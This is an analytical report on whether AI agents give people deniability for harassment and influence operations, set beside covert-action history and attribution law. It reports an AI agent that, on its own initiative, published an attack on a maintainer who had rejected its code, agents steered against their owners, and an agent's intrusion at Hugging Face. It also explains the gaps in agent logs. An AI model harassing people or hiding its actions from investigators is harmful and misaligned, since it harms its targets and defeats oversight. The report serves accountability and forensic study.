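# AI agents as deniable proxies for harassment and influence operations

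## Deniability, intermediaries and AI agents

Plausible deniability is the ability to believably deny responsibility for an act. Governments, firms and individuals have long sought it by working through intermediaries such as militias and contractors. AI agents are a newer kind of intermediary. They are programs built on language models that use tools and online accounts to pursue a goal over many steps.

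In 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of a public software library who had rejected its code. The person who set up and ran the agent came forward anonymously and wrote "I did not instruct it", according to the target's account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Outsiders could not check this claim because the only activity record they could see covered what the agent had done on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

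The operator's sentence may be true, but someone who had ordered the attack would write the same thing. Whether AI agents give people a new kind of deniability depends partly on how often outsiders cannot tell which is the case. The question here concerns harassment and influence operations. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or silence people while hiding who is behind it. The principal is the person, firm or state that wants such an act or benefits from it. An intermediary becomes a proxy when the principal uses it to avoid acting openly.

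### Plausible and implausible deniability

The classic definition of deniability comes from the United States. On 18 June 1948 the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, issued directive NSC 10/2, which told the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to conduct covert operations. According to the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, the directive required planners to keep American responsibility "not evident to unauthorized persons" and to ensure that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". The second requirement allowed for operations that came to light anyway, for which the government wanted a believable denial ready.

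The directive listed propaganda first, before sabotage and help for guerrillas. The council had already given the CIA "psychological" work in December 1947, partly because the agency controlled unvouchered funds and could pay for operations with little risk of exposure in Washington. Even then, the government was hiding operations from people at home as well as abroad, and payment records could expose one.

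*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) argues that this tradition conflates visibility, which is whether people can see the sponsor's involvement, with acknowledgement, which is whether the sponsor admits to it. An act that is neither visible nor acknowledged is plausibly deniable in the 1948 sense. The paper uses the term "implausible deniability" for acts that are visible but unacknowledged. For example, American newspapers reported on the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, and in the 1980s senators toured the Afghan–Pakistani border to look at a supposedly secret war.

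By 1964, British officials distinguished between "untraceable" and "deniable" operations. In an untraceable operation, the government's hand "at best will not even be suspected and at worst cannot be proved". An operation was deniable if suspicion was likely and some evidence existed, but ministers thought it politically feasible to deny complicity in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain's covert campaign in Yemen was deniable. President Nasser of Egypt, whose interests it attacked, knew who was running it and sent them a Christmas card.

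A denial that few believe can still be useful. Cormac and Aldrich point out that an open admission invites condemnation and retaliation, while silence lets an opponent who does not want a wider fight behave as if nothing had happened. A state may also benefit when others see through its denials. Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor, for example, could warn Iran only if Iran did so. Exposure without admission can also make a government look more powerful than it is, because people begin to suspect its involvement everywhere. Harassment could plausibly work in the same way. A dissident who suspects that a state is behind the threats may be more frightened, and the state still does not have to answer for them. However, the state loses some control over the effect, which depends partly on rumour and misreading.

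They concede that their evidence is biased, because operations that stayed hidden are missing from the historical record. Nobody can therefore say how common properly plausible denial has been, though the distinction does not depend on how common it was.

The political scientist Michael Poznansky distinguishes two models of deniability by whom they protect. In the state model, a country denies responsibility for an operation, mainly for international reasons, and exposure can come from many directions. In the executive model, a leader denies blame for the operation, typically by claiming not to have known about it. The reasons for secrecy are then domestic and there are fewer sources of exposure, but the practice is hard to reconcile with democracy because it shields leaders from the people entitled to judge them. A government may admit to an operation while its leader blames subordinates,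 just as a company may admit that a contractor smeared a critic while its chief executive claims not to have known. Officials have not always specified which kind of deniability they meant. John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, called plausible deniability "simply a concept" at the Iran-Contra hearings of 1987.

### Why audiences need different amounts of proof

The target, the public, an ally and a court have different standards for accepting a denial. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of confidence about who carried out an attack, from deniability, a political condition that the attacker creates and that can persist even when people are almost certain who was responsible. Iran, for example, denied responsibility for the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence.

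The target often knows who is responsible but has difficulty proving it to others. The victim of a cyberattack, for example, may be unable to publish its proof without revealing an unpatched weakness or how it detected the intruder. Most people cannot assess the technical evidence, so even a modest doubt can leave the public unconvinced. An ally may have its own reasons to accept the doubt. Cormac and Aldrich observe that an unacknowledged attack exploits the slowness of collective bodies such as NATO, whose members must agree on what happened before they can respond.

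A court needs stronger evidence than the public does, and on a narrower question. It usually has to establish what a particular person did and, for many offences, what that person intended or could have foreseen. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article, argues that an AI system's autonomy obscures these elements. In its copyright example, the user gives a general instruction and the software does the specific copying, which leaves the human act too remote to support liability under the usual tests. A court may therefore find a case unproven even when the public feels sure who was responsible.

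Even a successful denial may not fully protect an attacker from retaliation. Sukin and Hedgecock ran survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy, describing attacks carried out through proxies or by cyber means. The cadets were more inclined to escalate after deniable attacks than after undeniable ones, but they chose milder responses. Cadets do not yet make such decisions, and a hypothetical attack has no consequences for them, so the result is at most suggestive for real crises.

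Audiences also reason without any direct evidence. Joseph and Malis (2026), in *Cover Stories*, build a formal model of an observer who knows what a government wants and what it is able to do, sees the wanted outcome arrive, and draws conclusions. A stripped-down version fits in a line. Let q be the observer's prior belief that the principal would act secretly, α the chance that a secret act brings about the outcome, β the chance that the outcome happens without one, and λ the chance that a secret act comes to light. If the outcome occurs and nothing comes to light, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a secret act at

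qα(1 − λ) / [qα(1 − λ) + (1 − q)β]

With invented figures of q = 0.2, α = 0.6, λ = 0.3 and β = 0.05, suspicion rises from 20% to about 68% without any leaked documents. If β is 0.3 instead, so that such outcomes often happen anyway, suspicion rises only to about 26%. Joseph and Malis use this sort of reasoning to explain why governments stage ineffective public measures alongside effective secret ones, because the public measure offers another explanation for the success. An intermediary that sometimes acts unasked could also offer another explanation. The more often AI agents do harm that nobody ordered, the easier it becomes to believe a principal who denies ordering it.

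### Four denials

Principals also differ in what they deny. The four categories below are this report's own. Suppose a dog has bitten a postman, who knocks at a door to complain.

- The link: "That is not my dog."
- Knowledge: "I did not know it was out."
- Instruction: "I never set it on you."
- Control: "Someone else was egging it on."

The order of these denials matters a little, because people tend to move down the list as evidence arrives. Anyone who says "I never set it on you" has more or less admitted to owning the dog. Similarly, the anonymous operator of 2026 conceded the link to the agent but denied giving the instruction. Evidence that disproves one denial can leave the next intact, as when a collar tag proves who owns the dog but not what the owner told it to do.

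*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which concerns cyber operations that states' AI systems initiate, makes a similar separation for international law. It treats whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as three findings, none of which entails another. Under its rule for deployment, activating a system is enough to engage the state's responsibility if a record identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated it. Under such a rule, even a truthful denial of having given instructions would be irrelevant.

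The denial of control has some substance for AI agents, though it can sound like the weakest of the four. In the case studies of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people could guide AI agents into actions that directly conflicted with their owners' interests.

### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent has parts that an investigator can inspect, and human choices enter at every one of them. The agent in the 2026 case ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people run a personal AI assistant on their own machines. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw on a virtual computer, carried out a series of actions, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action to see what traces it left.

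OpenClaw works in a loop. It sends the latest message and background text to a language model. If the model's reply calls for a tool, OpenClaw runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and sends it all back to the model, repeating until the job is done.

The model reasons and picks each step. Its developer, the company that trained it, has shaped how it tends to behave, but the operator chooses which model to use and can switch midway. OpenClaw records that choice in its settings and session files, including any switch made mid-session. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company may also hold a record outside the operator's control. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) assume that the company logs the input, output, time and account of every call and keeps these logs for a limited period. No such log exists if the operator runs an open-weight model,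 one whose parameters anyone can download, on a private machine.

Standing instructions are plain text files that specify the model's character, its limits and what it should attend to regularly. The operator can write them, keep the defaults, or let the agent revise them. The session transcript records changes the agent makes with its own tools, but not changes a person makes in a text editor. This gap is serious when an operator denies having instructed an attack, because a few lines about temperament might make an attack likely without anyone ordering one.

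The agent's memory carries over between sessions and consists of daily notes, a longer-term file and a profile of the user. A person can add to it by asking the agent to remember something, and the agent adds more as it works. The daily notes have dates in their filenames, but OpenClaw keeps no lasting copy of the exact text the model was given at a particular moment, so an investigator can only approximate that text.

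The agent can use tools to run commands, operate a browser or send email. The operator decides which tools to allow and can make risky calls wait for human approval. An operator who approved a call can hardly deny knowing about it. OpenClaw's transcript records every call with its arguments and result, so there is usually better evidence of what the agent did than of why it did it.

The agent reaches other people through accounts that somebody decided to open or connect, under a real or false name. Login credentials are stored on the operator's machine, and the platform may hold registration and payment details. These records mainly help link the agent to a person, but they can occasionally also show who gave an order. For example, when a command arrives through the messaging service Telegram, OpenClaw can store the sender's name, user number and the time with it.

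Scheduled tasks let the agent act while nobody is at the keyboard. A person may ask for one, or the agent may create one as part of a larger job. OpenClaw stores the schedule and a log of each run, so an investigator can identify activity that no user message immediately preceded. A person may still have wanted that activity and set the schedule weeks before. An investigator can also mistake an agent's order for a person's. When an agent passes part of a job to a subagent, a temporary helper, the subagent's transcript shows the parent agent's order as though a human user had typed it.

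Gruber and Hilgert would use traces like these to classify each act as directly instructed by the user, derived by interpretation from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. An act may be indeterminate for several reasons. Rerunning an agent will not necessarily reproduce what it did, since the same request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled task and sometimes a line in a standing-instruction file. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours. Several leading developers release only summaries of a model's reasoning, and a model's stated reasoning often omits cues that shaped its answer. These problems arise even when the operator cooperates and the disk is intact. An operator with something to hide may wipe the disk or refuse to hand it over, although a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript can reveal tampering.

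The larger difficulty is that no single party holds the whole record. Chocron and colleagues describe a victim who sees the harmful act but cannot tell which company's model the agent used, or which customer account was behind it. The model company sees that customer's calls but not what the agent did with the answers. In 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and contained an intrusion by an AI agent, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own tests. No one established that these were the same incident until the two investigations came together. Chocron and colleagues write that human attackers create the same difficulty and that AI agents are not inherently more anonymous than people.

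### The questions for each case

The cases that follow involve a guerrilla army, a company and a good deal of software. To keep them comparable, each one faces the same questions:

- Who wanted the act?
- What did the principal instruct?
- What did the intermediary decide?
- What did the principal deny, and to whom?
- What evidence upheld the denial or broke it?

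## The Nicaraguan contras: how far a sponsor answers for a proxy

The contras were rebels who fought Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government in the 1980s, largely with American money. Nicaragua sued the United States over the war at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. In 1986 the judges held the United States responsible for several attacks on ports and oil installations, but not for the contras' alleged abuses of civilians. Lawyers still disagree about the test the judges used to reach this result.

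### How the United States built up the contras

Former soldiers of the National Guard began raiding Nicaragua from Honduras in 1979, after the Somoza government they had served fell. A Sandinista commander told the Court that the early bands mainly rustled cattle and killed some civilians near the border. According to Nicaragua, President Reagan authorised the CIA in March 1981 to act against the Sandinistas. Edgar Chamorro, a rebel leader who left the movement in 1984, said that the agency arranged the mergers that created the main rebel force, the FDN, and that it chose or approved the FDN's leaders. According to press reports, the contras grew from about 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983.

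Accounts differ on how closely the CIA directed the contras. Chamorro said its officers gave orders. For instance, they told the FDN to spare farms and crops in 1983 and to do the opposite in 1984. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in May 1983 that the contras were an independent force and that Washington could control them only by cutting off aid.

For some attacks the CIA bypassed the contras and paid Latin Americans whom it called "unilaterally controlled Latino assets", or UCLAs. They blew up an oil pipeline, raided the port of Corinto and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours, working from speedboats with a CIA mother ship offshore. Chamorro said the CIA told the FDN to claim responsibility for raids the FDN had no part in, though the judges thought his evidence about who carried them out was probably hearsay.

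In October 1983, nine days after the Corinto raid, Reagan defended covert action in general and refused to comment on particular operations. But in a television interview in May 1984, he said that "the Nicaraguan rebels" had planted the mines. His denial of a US link to the mining was implausible by then, because the Senate had heard seven weeks earlier that he had approved the CIA's mining plan himself.

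The CIA also gave the FDN a manual on psychological operations in 1983. It discouraged indiscriminate violence against civilians, but advised the rebels to "neutralize" selected judges and officials in front of an assembled crowd, to hire professional criminals for particular jobs, and to steer demonstrators into clashes in which someone would die and become a martyr. According to press reports, a low-level contract employee wrote the manual. The House committee found that it was originally meant to moderate the contras' behaviour, and that most CIA officials first learned of it from the news. The contras decided for themselves how to use it. Chamorro had some of the worst pages torn out of about 2,000 copies, but he said some unit commanders thought murder and mutilation were the best way to win civilians' loyalty.

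### The secret funding and the president's ignorance

Congress restricted funding for the contras in stages. It first barred aid meant to overthrow the Nicaraguan government, then capped spending at $24 million for the 1984 budget year. From October 1984, the Boland Amendment banned direct or indirect support for military operations in Nicaragua. In 1985, Congress allowed $27 million for food, clothing, medicine and other humanitarian aid, but barred the CIA from administering it.

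Reagan told his advisers to keep the contras together "body and soul", and he said he also told them to obey the law. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who later investigated the affair, called these "two virtually incompatible objectives" in *President Reagan*, a chapter of his final report. Staff of the National Security Council, above all Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, took over the work that the CIA could no longer do. Saudi Arabia contributed $32 million and Taiwan $2 million. Private donors gave another $1.7 million through a tax-exempt foundation, and about $4 million came from secret sales of American weapons to Iran, which the administration hoped would free hostages in the Middle East.

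The operation collapsed within two months. According to the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary*, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane on 5 October 1986 and captured an American crewman, Eugene Hasenfus, who said he worked for the CIA. A Lebanese publication reported the arms sales to Iran on 3 November. On 25 November the attorney general announced that some of the proceeds had gone to the contras.

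The government could no longer deny the link, so the argument moved to what the president had known. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, had approved the diversion of the Iranian money. In a transcript of his 1987 congressional testimony published by Brown University, he said he made "a very deliberate decision not to ask the President", so that Reagan could deny knowledge if the story leaked. He was sure Reagan would have approved. Asked whether the president should have had the choice, he replied that he had not thought about that at the time. If this account is true, Reagan's denial was truthful because a subordinate had arranged it in advance, which makes this an unusually pure case of the executive model of deniability.

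The resupply operation was kept secret from Congress, which was also an audience for the denial. Poindexter testified that he had deliberately withheld information about the operation from the House Intelligence Committee, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported. The Senate committee's chief counsel, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987), left the public to judge whether it was hearing the truth or a cover story. Representative Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House committee, raised an objection that applies even if the denial of knowledge was true. He told Poindexter that if the president did not know, "he should have known", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Members Scold Poindexter*.

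According to the Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, Poindexter told Congress that the president had not known of the diversion, but when he faced prison himself, he tried to persuade a jury that the president had approved his actions, including those behind the charges. Some of the best evidence came from computer messages that Poindexter and North had deleted, 5,012 by Poindexter and 736 by North. The White House routinely kept two weeks of back-up tapes, and investigators recovered the messages from those. The jury convicted Poindexter of five felonies, but an appeals court overturned the verdict over the use of testimony he had given Congress under immunity.

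Nobody proved that Reagan knew of the diversion. Poindexter was the only person who could have given direct evidence, and North had destroyed records on a large scale. The Independent Counsel, Lawrence Walsh, doubted that Reagan would have put up with Iran's repeated affronts in 1986 unless he knew that the sales were funding the contras, but an inference from motive could not support a criminal case. Walsh also concluded that senior advisers had tried to make scapegoats of Poindexter, North and Poindexter's predecessor, Robert McFarlane, and that in an important sense they succeeded.

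### What the Court attributed to the United States

The judges in The Hague decided the Nicaraguan case a few months before Hasenfus's plane came down. The United States had refused to take part in this phase of the case, so nobody cross-examined Nicaragua's witnesses. The judges therefore treated friendly testimony with caution and gave special weight to officials' admissions of facts that hurt their own side.

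The judges of the International Court of Justice attributed the mining of Nicaraguan ports to the United States because the people who laid the mines were paid by an American agency, followed its instructions and worked under American supervision. They attributed most of the speedboat and helicopter raids to the United States on similar grounds. They excluded two attacks, including an air raid on Managua airport, because they lacked evidence that American personnel or the CIA's paid Latin American operatives had taken part. The rebels had reportedly bought the aircraft used in the airport raid from the CIA, but the purchase did not show that the CIA had planned the raid.

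The United States itself funded, trained and armed the contras, and the judges found by twelve votes to three that this breached its duty not to intervene in another state's affairs. It was harder to decide whether the United States was also responsible for the killings, torture, rape and kidnapping that Nicaragua blamed on the contras, since American forces had not carried them out. Nicaragua argued that the contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy, which would have made the United States responsible for everything they did.

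The Court rejected this. It accepted that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, and that at one stage the contras could not have run their most important operations without American support. But even "preponderant or decisive" American participation in funding the force, choosing its targets and planning its operations was not enough. The United States would be responsible for an abuse only if it had "effective control" of the operation during which it occurred. Under this test, the judges did not need to decide whether the alleged abuses had happened.

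The manual shows how narrow the distinction between a sponsor's acts and its proxy's could be. In *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice found by fourteen votes to one that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by distributing the manual. But it found no basis for treating any resulting violations as American acts, so the contras answered for those.

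Secrecy also affected the evidence of dependence. The judges noted that the contras had kept fighting after Congress stopped military aid in October 1984, which weakened the claim that they depended completely on Washington. The judges knew that private Americans were helping the contras with the government's knowledge, but they had no account of North's network, which only became public that autumn. The concealment helped the United States, which was boycotting the court, by making the contras look more independent than they were. Full disclosure might not have changed the ruling, however, since Nicaragua would still have had to prove that the United States controlled particular operations.

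### Overall control and the 2007 judgment

The ICTY (1999), the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, rejected the Nicaragua test for organised armed groups in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Belgrade, because this affected whether the war counted as international. The appeals judges required only "overall control", meaning that the state must equip and finance the group and also coordinate or help plan its general military activity, but need not order any specific crime.

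The judges gave two reasons. The first was that a state should not be able to act through other people and then dissociate itself when they break the law. An armed group has a chain of command, so a state that controls the group as a whole can expect its members to obey. The second reason, which the judges treated as decisive, was that the Nicaragua test conflicted with earlier court decisions and state practice. In one of those decisions, a tribunal held Iran responsible when revolutionary guards forced Americans out of their homes in 1979, without asking whether anyone had specifically ordered the guards to do it.

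The ICTY kept a stricter rule for lone individuals and unorganised groups, under which a state is responsible only if it gave specific instructions for the unlawful act or publicly approved it afterwards. The judges added a different case, in which a state hires someone for a lawful job and that person acts unlawfully while doing it. Their example was a private detective who is asked to protect a foreign diplomat but mistreats him. The state is responsible because it gave the detective the task, although it never wanted the mistreatment.

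In 2007 the International Court of Justice returned to its own test in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men. The judgment set out two ways a state can be responsible for a group's acts. The group counts as part of the state if it acts in "complete dependence" on it and is merely its instrument. Otherwise the state must have given instructions for, or exercised effective control over, each operation in which violations occurred. The judges found neither at Srebrenica, but they did find that Belgrade had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide. They noted that Belgrade's claim to have been powerless hardly fitted its known influence over the Bosnian Serb army.

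Antonio Cassese, who had sat on the Tadić appeal, disputed the Court's treatment of overall control. In *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, Cassese (2007) recounts that the Court set the test aside because the tribunal's job was to try individuals rather than rule on state responsibility, and because the test would stretch that responsibility too far. The second reason has some merit, since under overall control a state can answer for a crime it neither ordered nor wanted. Under effective control, though, a state that finances an army can avoid answering for the army's crimes by leaving the details to the commanders.

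The Court's 2007 wording matches Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Article 8 covers a "person or group of persons" acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In a March 2026 analysis, Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes both tests as still in use. Lawyers generally accept overall control in the law of armed conflict, while the Court's stricter test governs ordinary state responsibility. Suggesting targets, providing money or ignoring a group's conduct is not enough under the stricter test.

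### The control trade-off

Political scientists explain such arrangements with principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study people who delegate work, such as employers and managers. The party that delegates is the "principal" and the party that acts for it is the "agent", so here "agent" means the proxy. Idean Salehyan applied the theory to rebels in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (2010). A state that backs rebels spares its own soldiers and avoids some of the burdens of open war, but it gives up control to people who have their own aims and know more than the state does about events in the field.

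An ordinary employer deals with this by choosing staff carefully, watching them and punishing misconduct. *Agents of Destruction?* (2010), by Daniel Byman and Sarah Kreps, extends the analysis to states that sponsor terrorist groups. These remedies conflict with a sponsor's deniability, because an inspection visit or a written order is also evidence of the relationship.

In *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* (2014), Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood examined how foreign sponsorship of rebels affects civilians. Rebels with foreign money need less from the local population and so have less reason to treat it well. The paper argues that democracies with strong human rights lobbies have more reason to restrain a proxy, but that having several sponsors makes restraint harder because none can discipline the group alone. The contras only partly fit this argument. Congress pressed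 the administration over atrocities, but the contras found other funders once Congress withdrew its support.

The United States controlled some of its proxies in Nicaragua tightly and others loosely. The CIA paid, supervised and instructed the UCLAs, who attacked the targets it wanted, and the Court attributed those attacks to the United States. The CIA had less control over the contras, and the Court found that they remained responsible for their own abuses. The manual, an attempt to tighten that control, became the evidence that Washington had encouraged violations. Loose control also caused trouble inside the government. The Independent Counsel concluded that the off-the-books operations gave junior personnel an opportunity to commit financial crimes.

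A sponsor might weigh these risks as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose an unwanted atrocity would do the sponsor 50 units of harm through lost support and damaged aims, and proof of legally sufficient control would do it 40. The expected harm is the chance of an atrocity times 50, plus the chance of proof times 40.

| Control over the proxy | Chance of an unwanted atrocity | Chance that proof surfaces | Expected cost |
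|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40% | 10% | 24 |
| Moderate | 20% | 25% | 20 |
| Tight | 10% | 50% | 25 |

This sponsor does best with moderate control. A sponsor that hardly minds atrocities, and counts them as a loss of 10, would choose loose control, because its expected loss would be 8, compared with 12 and 21 for the other two options.

The result depends on the legal test. Under the overall control test, funding and general planning can be enough, so even a sponsor with loose control risks being held responsible. If the chances of proof become 40%, 45% and 50%, the original sponsor's expected losses become 36, 28 and 25, and tight control now has the lowest. A test that requires proof of specific orders gives sponsors a reason not to issue any, including orders not to commit abuses. The example leaves out at least one complication, which is that atrocities attract investigators, so loose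 control may also lead to exposure.

### Software and the "person or group of persons"

These tests all assume a human intermediary. Courts ask whether it received instructions, whether it had autonomy, and whether it belonged to an organisation with a chain of command. An AI agent can receive instructions and depart from them, but Article 8 covers the conduct of persons, and software has no legal personality in international law.

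Lawyers have so far mostly dealt with state-run software by focusing on the people who use it. Chatham House discusses malware that keeps operating after the person who released it is no longer involved, but it still assesses that person's participation in a conflict. It applies the same reasoning to the destructive NotPetya malware, which American prosecutors accused six Russian military intelligence officers of deploying. The officers' agency is an organ of the Russian state, so its activities are attributable to Russia under Article 4, which covers state organs, without proof that Moscow controlled every step the malware took.

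On this view, a state whose own officials run an AI agent gains little by arguing that the software acted on its own, because the officials' decision to run it is the state's conduct. But the state is responsible only if that conduct also breaches an obligation, and the argument may matter there because some obligations depend on what officials knew or intended.

The plea would be much stronger if courts treated an AI agent as something like a person under Article 8. The state could then argue that it had not specifically instructed the agent to harass anyone, and the Tadić rule for lone individuals would support that argument. By analogy with the detective example, however, a state that assigned an AI agent a lawful task, such as answering critics online, would be responsible if the agent harassed them instead. The deployment rule in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* would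 make the comparison with a person unnecessary, provided investigators can obtain the record of who activated the system.

Responsibility is harder to prove when a private operator runs the agent for a state, because the victim must establish both the state's link to the operator and the operator's link to the agent. Article 8 applies to the operator, who is a person, so the victim must show that the state instructed the operator or effectively controlled the operation. The state may have asked only for help against its critics, and the operator may never have chosen the particular victim or message, so both could truthfully deny giving the specific instruction.

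A court might also not find the signs of dependence that it found in Nicaragua. Chatham House notes that the present criteria date from a time when proxies fought with weapons that mainly states could supply, whereas hackers can now buy their tools cheaply without a state's help. The contras needed aircraft, intelligence and regular deliveries of ammunition, all of which involved people and left records. An operator with an open-weight model and a few online accounts needs almost nothing from a sponsor except perhaps money.

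## Russia's Internet Research Agency: a contractor as the deniable party

The Internet Research Agency was a private company in St Petersburg whose staff posed online as ordinary people, most famously as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a restaurateur with large state catering contracts, funded it. Unlike the contras, the company needed little beyond an office, salaries and false names, so the Russian government could call it a businessman's private affair, and did so for years.

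### How the company worked

The most detailed public account of the company's early work is the indictment that Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference, obtained in February 2018. According to the indictment, the company registered in July 2013 and came to employ hundreds of people. By September 2016 the project it belonged to, which also targeted Russians and people in other countries, had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million. Two of Prigozhin's companies, Concord Management and Consulting and Concord Catering, sent the money through about 14 bank accounts in affiliates' names and labelled it as payment for software.

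The staff ran pages on race, immigration and religion under invented American identities, bought advertisements and persuaded real Americans to hold rallies. Managers gave the writers some freedom over wording but little over whom to attack. They told the writers to criticise Hillary Clinton and spare Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and in September 2016 an internal review faulted a page called Secured Borders for attacking Clinton too rarely.

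All this tied the work closely to Prigozhin, but the indictment did not tie it to the Russian state. Dabney Friedrich, the judge in the case against Concord, pointed out in July 2019 that the indictment alleged only private conduct by private actors. Three months later the Senate Intelligence Committee, which had access to classified intelligence and did not have to convince a jury, concluded that the Internet Research Agency had acted at the Kremlin's direction.

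The indictment alone would not meet the "effective control" test from the Nicaragua case. Chatham House mentions another argument, based on the rule that a state is responsible for bodies its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Some lawyers think the 2016 campaign could qualify because it was so systematic that the state ought to have known about it. That would be difficult to prove, because the rule applies only if Russian law granted that authority.

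### Denials and admissions

In June 2017 President Vladimir Putin suggested that "patriotic" Russian hackers might have acted on their own against the American election. A state can become responsible for private conduct by adopting it as its own, but Chatham House judges that this remark fell short because Putin did not clearly endorse the hackers' acts. A year later he told Austrian television that Prigozhin's activities were Prigozhin's own business, and compared him to the American financier George Soros. Putin was denying that the state was linked to Prigozhin or had instructed him. The comparison gave sympathetic listeners a reason to see the matter as ordinary.

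Prigozhin long denied any connection to the company. When Mueller charged him, he made little effort to persuade Americans, telling Russian state media that they see what they want to see and adding, "If they want to see the devil, let them see him."

On 7 November 2022, the day before the US midterm elections, Prigozhin said that "we" had interfered in American elections and would continue to. In February 2023 he said that he had invented the Internet Research Agency, founded it and run it for a long time. By then he was also openly leading the Wagner Group, a mercenary force fighting in Ukraine, and had more to gain from a fearsome reputation than from secrecy. He could no longer deny his link to the agency, but the Kremlin could still deny its own because he did not say that anyone in government had asked him to do it.

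Prigozhin led a brief mutiny in June 2023, an extreme example of a sponsor losing control of its proxy. His media businesses closed soon afterwards, and he died in a plane crash that August. Chatham House notes that the defence ministry now directly oversees many of Wagner's former operations in Africa.

### Removals, charges and a cyberattack

The platforms acted first, although only after the election. In September 2017 Facebook announced that it had found about 470 linked accounts and pages, which had spent roughly $100,000 on some 3,000 advertisements. By January 2018 Twitter had identified 3,814 accounts. Twitter also published data that let outsiders study the campaign. The removals deprived the Internet Research Agency of audiences it had spent years building, but did not stop it from opening new accounts. In October 2019 Facebook took down another network, mostly on Instagram, that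 showed some links to the agency.

Mueller's indictment of 16 February 2018 named 13 Russians and three companies, including both Concord firms. None of the individuals appeared in court, but Concord Management pleaded not guilty through American lawyers. This entitled it to see evidence while its owner stayed in Russia. In January 2019 prosecutors reported that someone had altered files from this evidence and posted them online, apparently to discredit the investigation. The Justice Department dropped the charges against the two Concord companies on 16 March 2020, shortly before the trial. It argued that a trial could expose sensitive investigative methods and that a conviction would bring no meaningful punishment. The charges against the Internet Research Agency and the individuals remained.

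The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the company, Prigozhin and other defendants in March 2018, but the funding continued. In a separate case that October, prosecutors charged the project's chief accountant and put its proposed budget for the first half of 2018 at more than $10 million. In September 2019 the Treasury imposed further sanctions, this time over attempts to influence the 2018 midterms, and listed three of Prigozhin's aircraft and a yacht. The sanctions may have made his travel and business harder, but the activity continued after the first round and prompted the second.

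US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, reportedly blocked the company's internet access on the day of the midterms, 6 November 2018, and for a short time afterwards. The Washington Post first reported the operation in February 2019, and President Trump confirmed it in 2020. A news site connected to Prigozhin acknowledged damage to some equipment but called the attack a failure. Even by the American account, the block was brief, but it came when false claims about the vote count could have done unusual harm.

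In March 2020 CNN, working with researchers at Clemson University, exposed a group in Ghana that was posting about race in America for people connected to the Internet Research Agency. Facebook removed 49 Facebook accounts, 69 pages and 85 Instagram accounts run by the group, and Twitter removed 71 accounts. Facebook said some of the local staff knew whom they were working for and others did not. Outsourcing moved the activity out of St Petersburg and added people who could truthfully deny knowing who was behind it. It also created more potential witnesses, and some of the Ghanaian staff spoke to reporters.

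### How far the accounts changed opinion

The best estimate of the 2016 campaign's direct effect comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They used a panel of 1,496 Americans surveyed in April and October 2016 and again after the vote, and collected the posts of every account each respondent followed. They checked whether people exposed to more Russian posts changed their views more.

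About 63% of respondents had at least one post from the company's accounts in their feeds, which implies some 32 million American Twitter users, but 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure and 10% for 98%. Strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Trump, received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

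Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in respondents' positions on eight issues, their ideology, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. They could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of the 18 attitude measures. Using a model, they estimated the change in the vote for Trump at −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

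That interval is less reassuring than the central estimate because the vote model alone cannot exclude an effect as large as Trump's winning margins, which were about 0.2 points in Michigan and less than 0.8 in both Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. However, Clinton would have needed all three states, and such an effect is unlikely because the posts were concentrated among committed Republicans.

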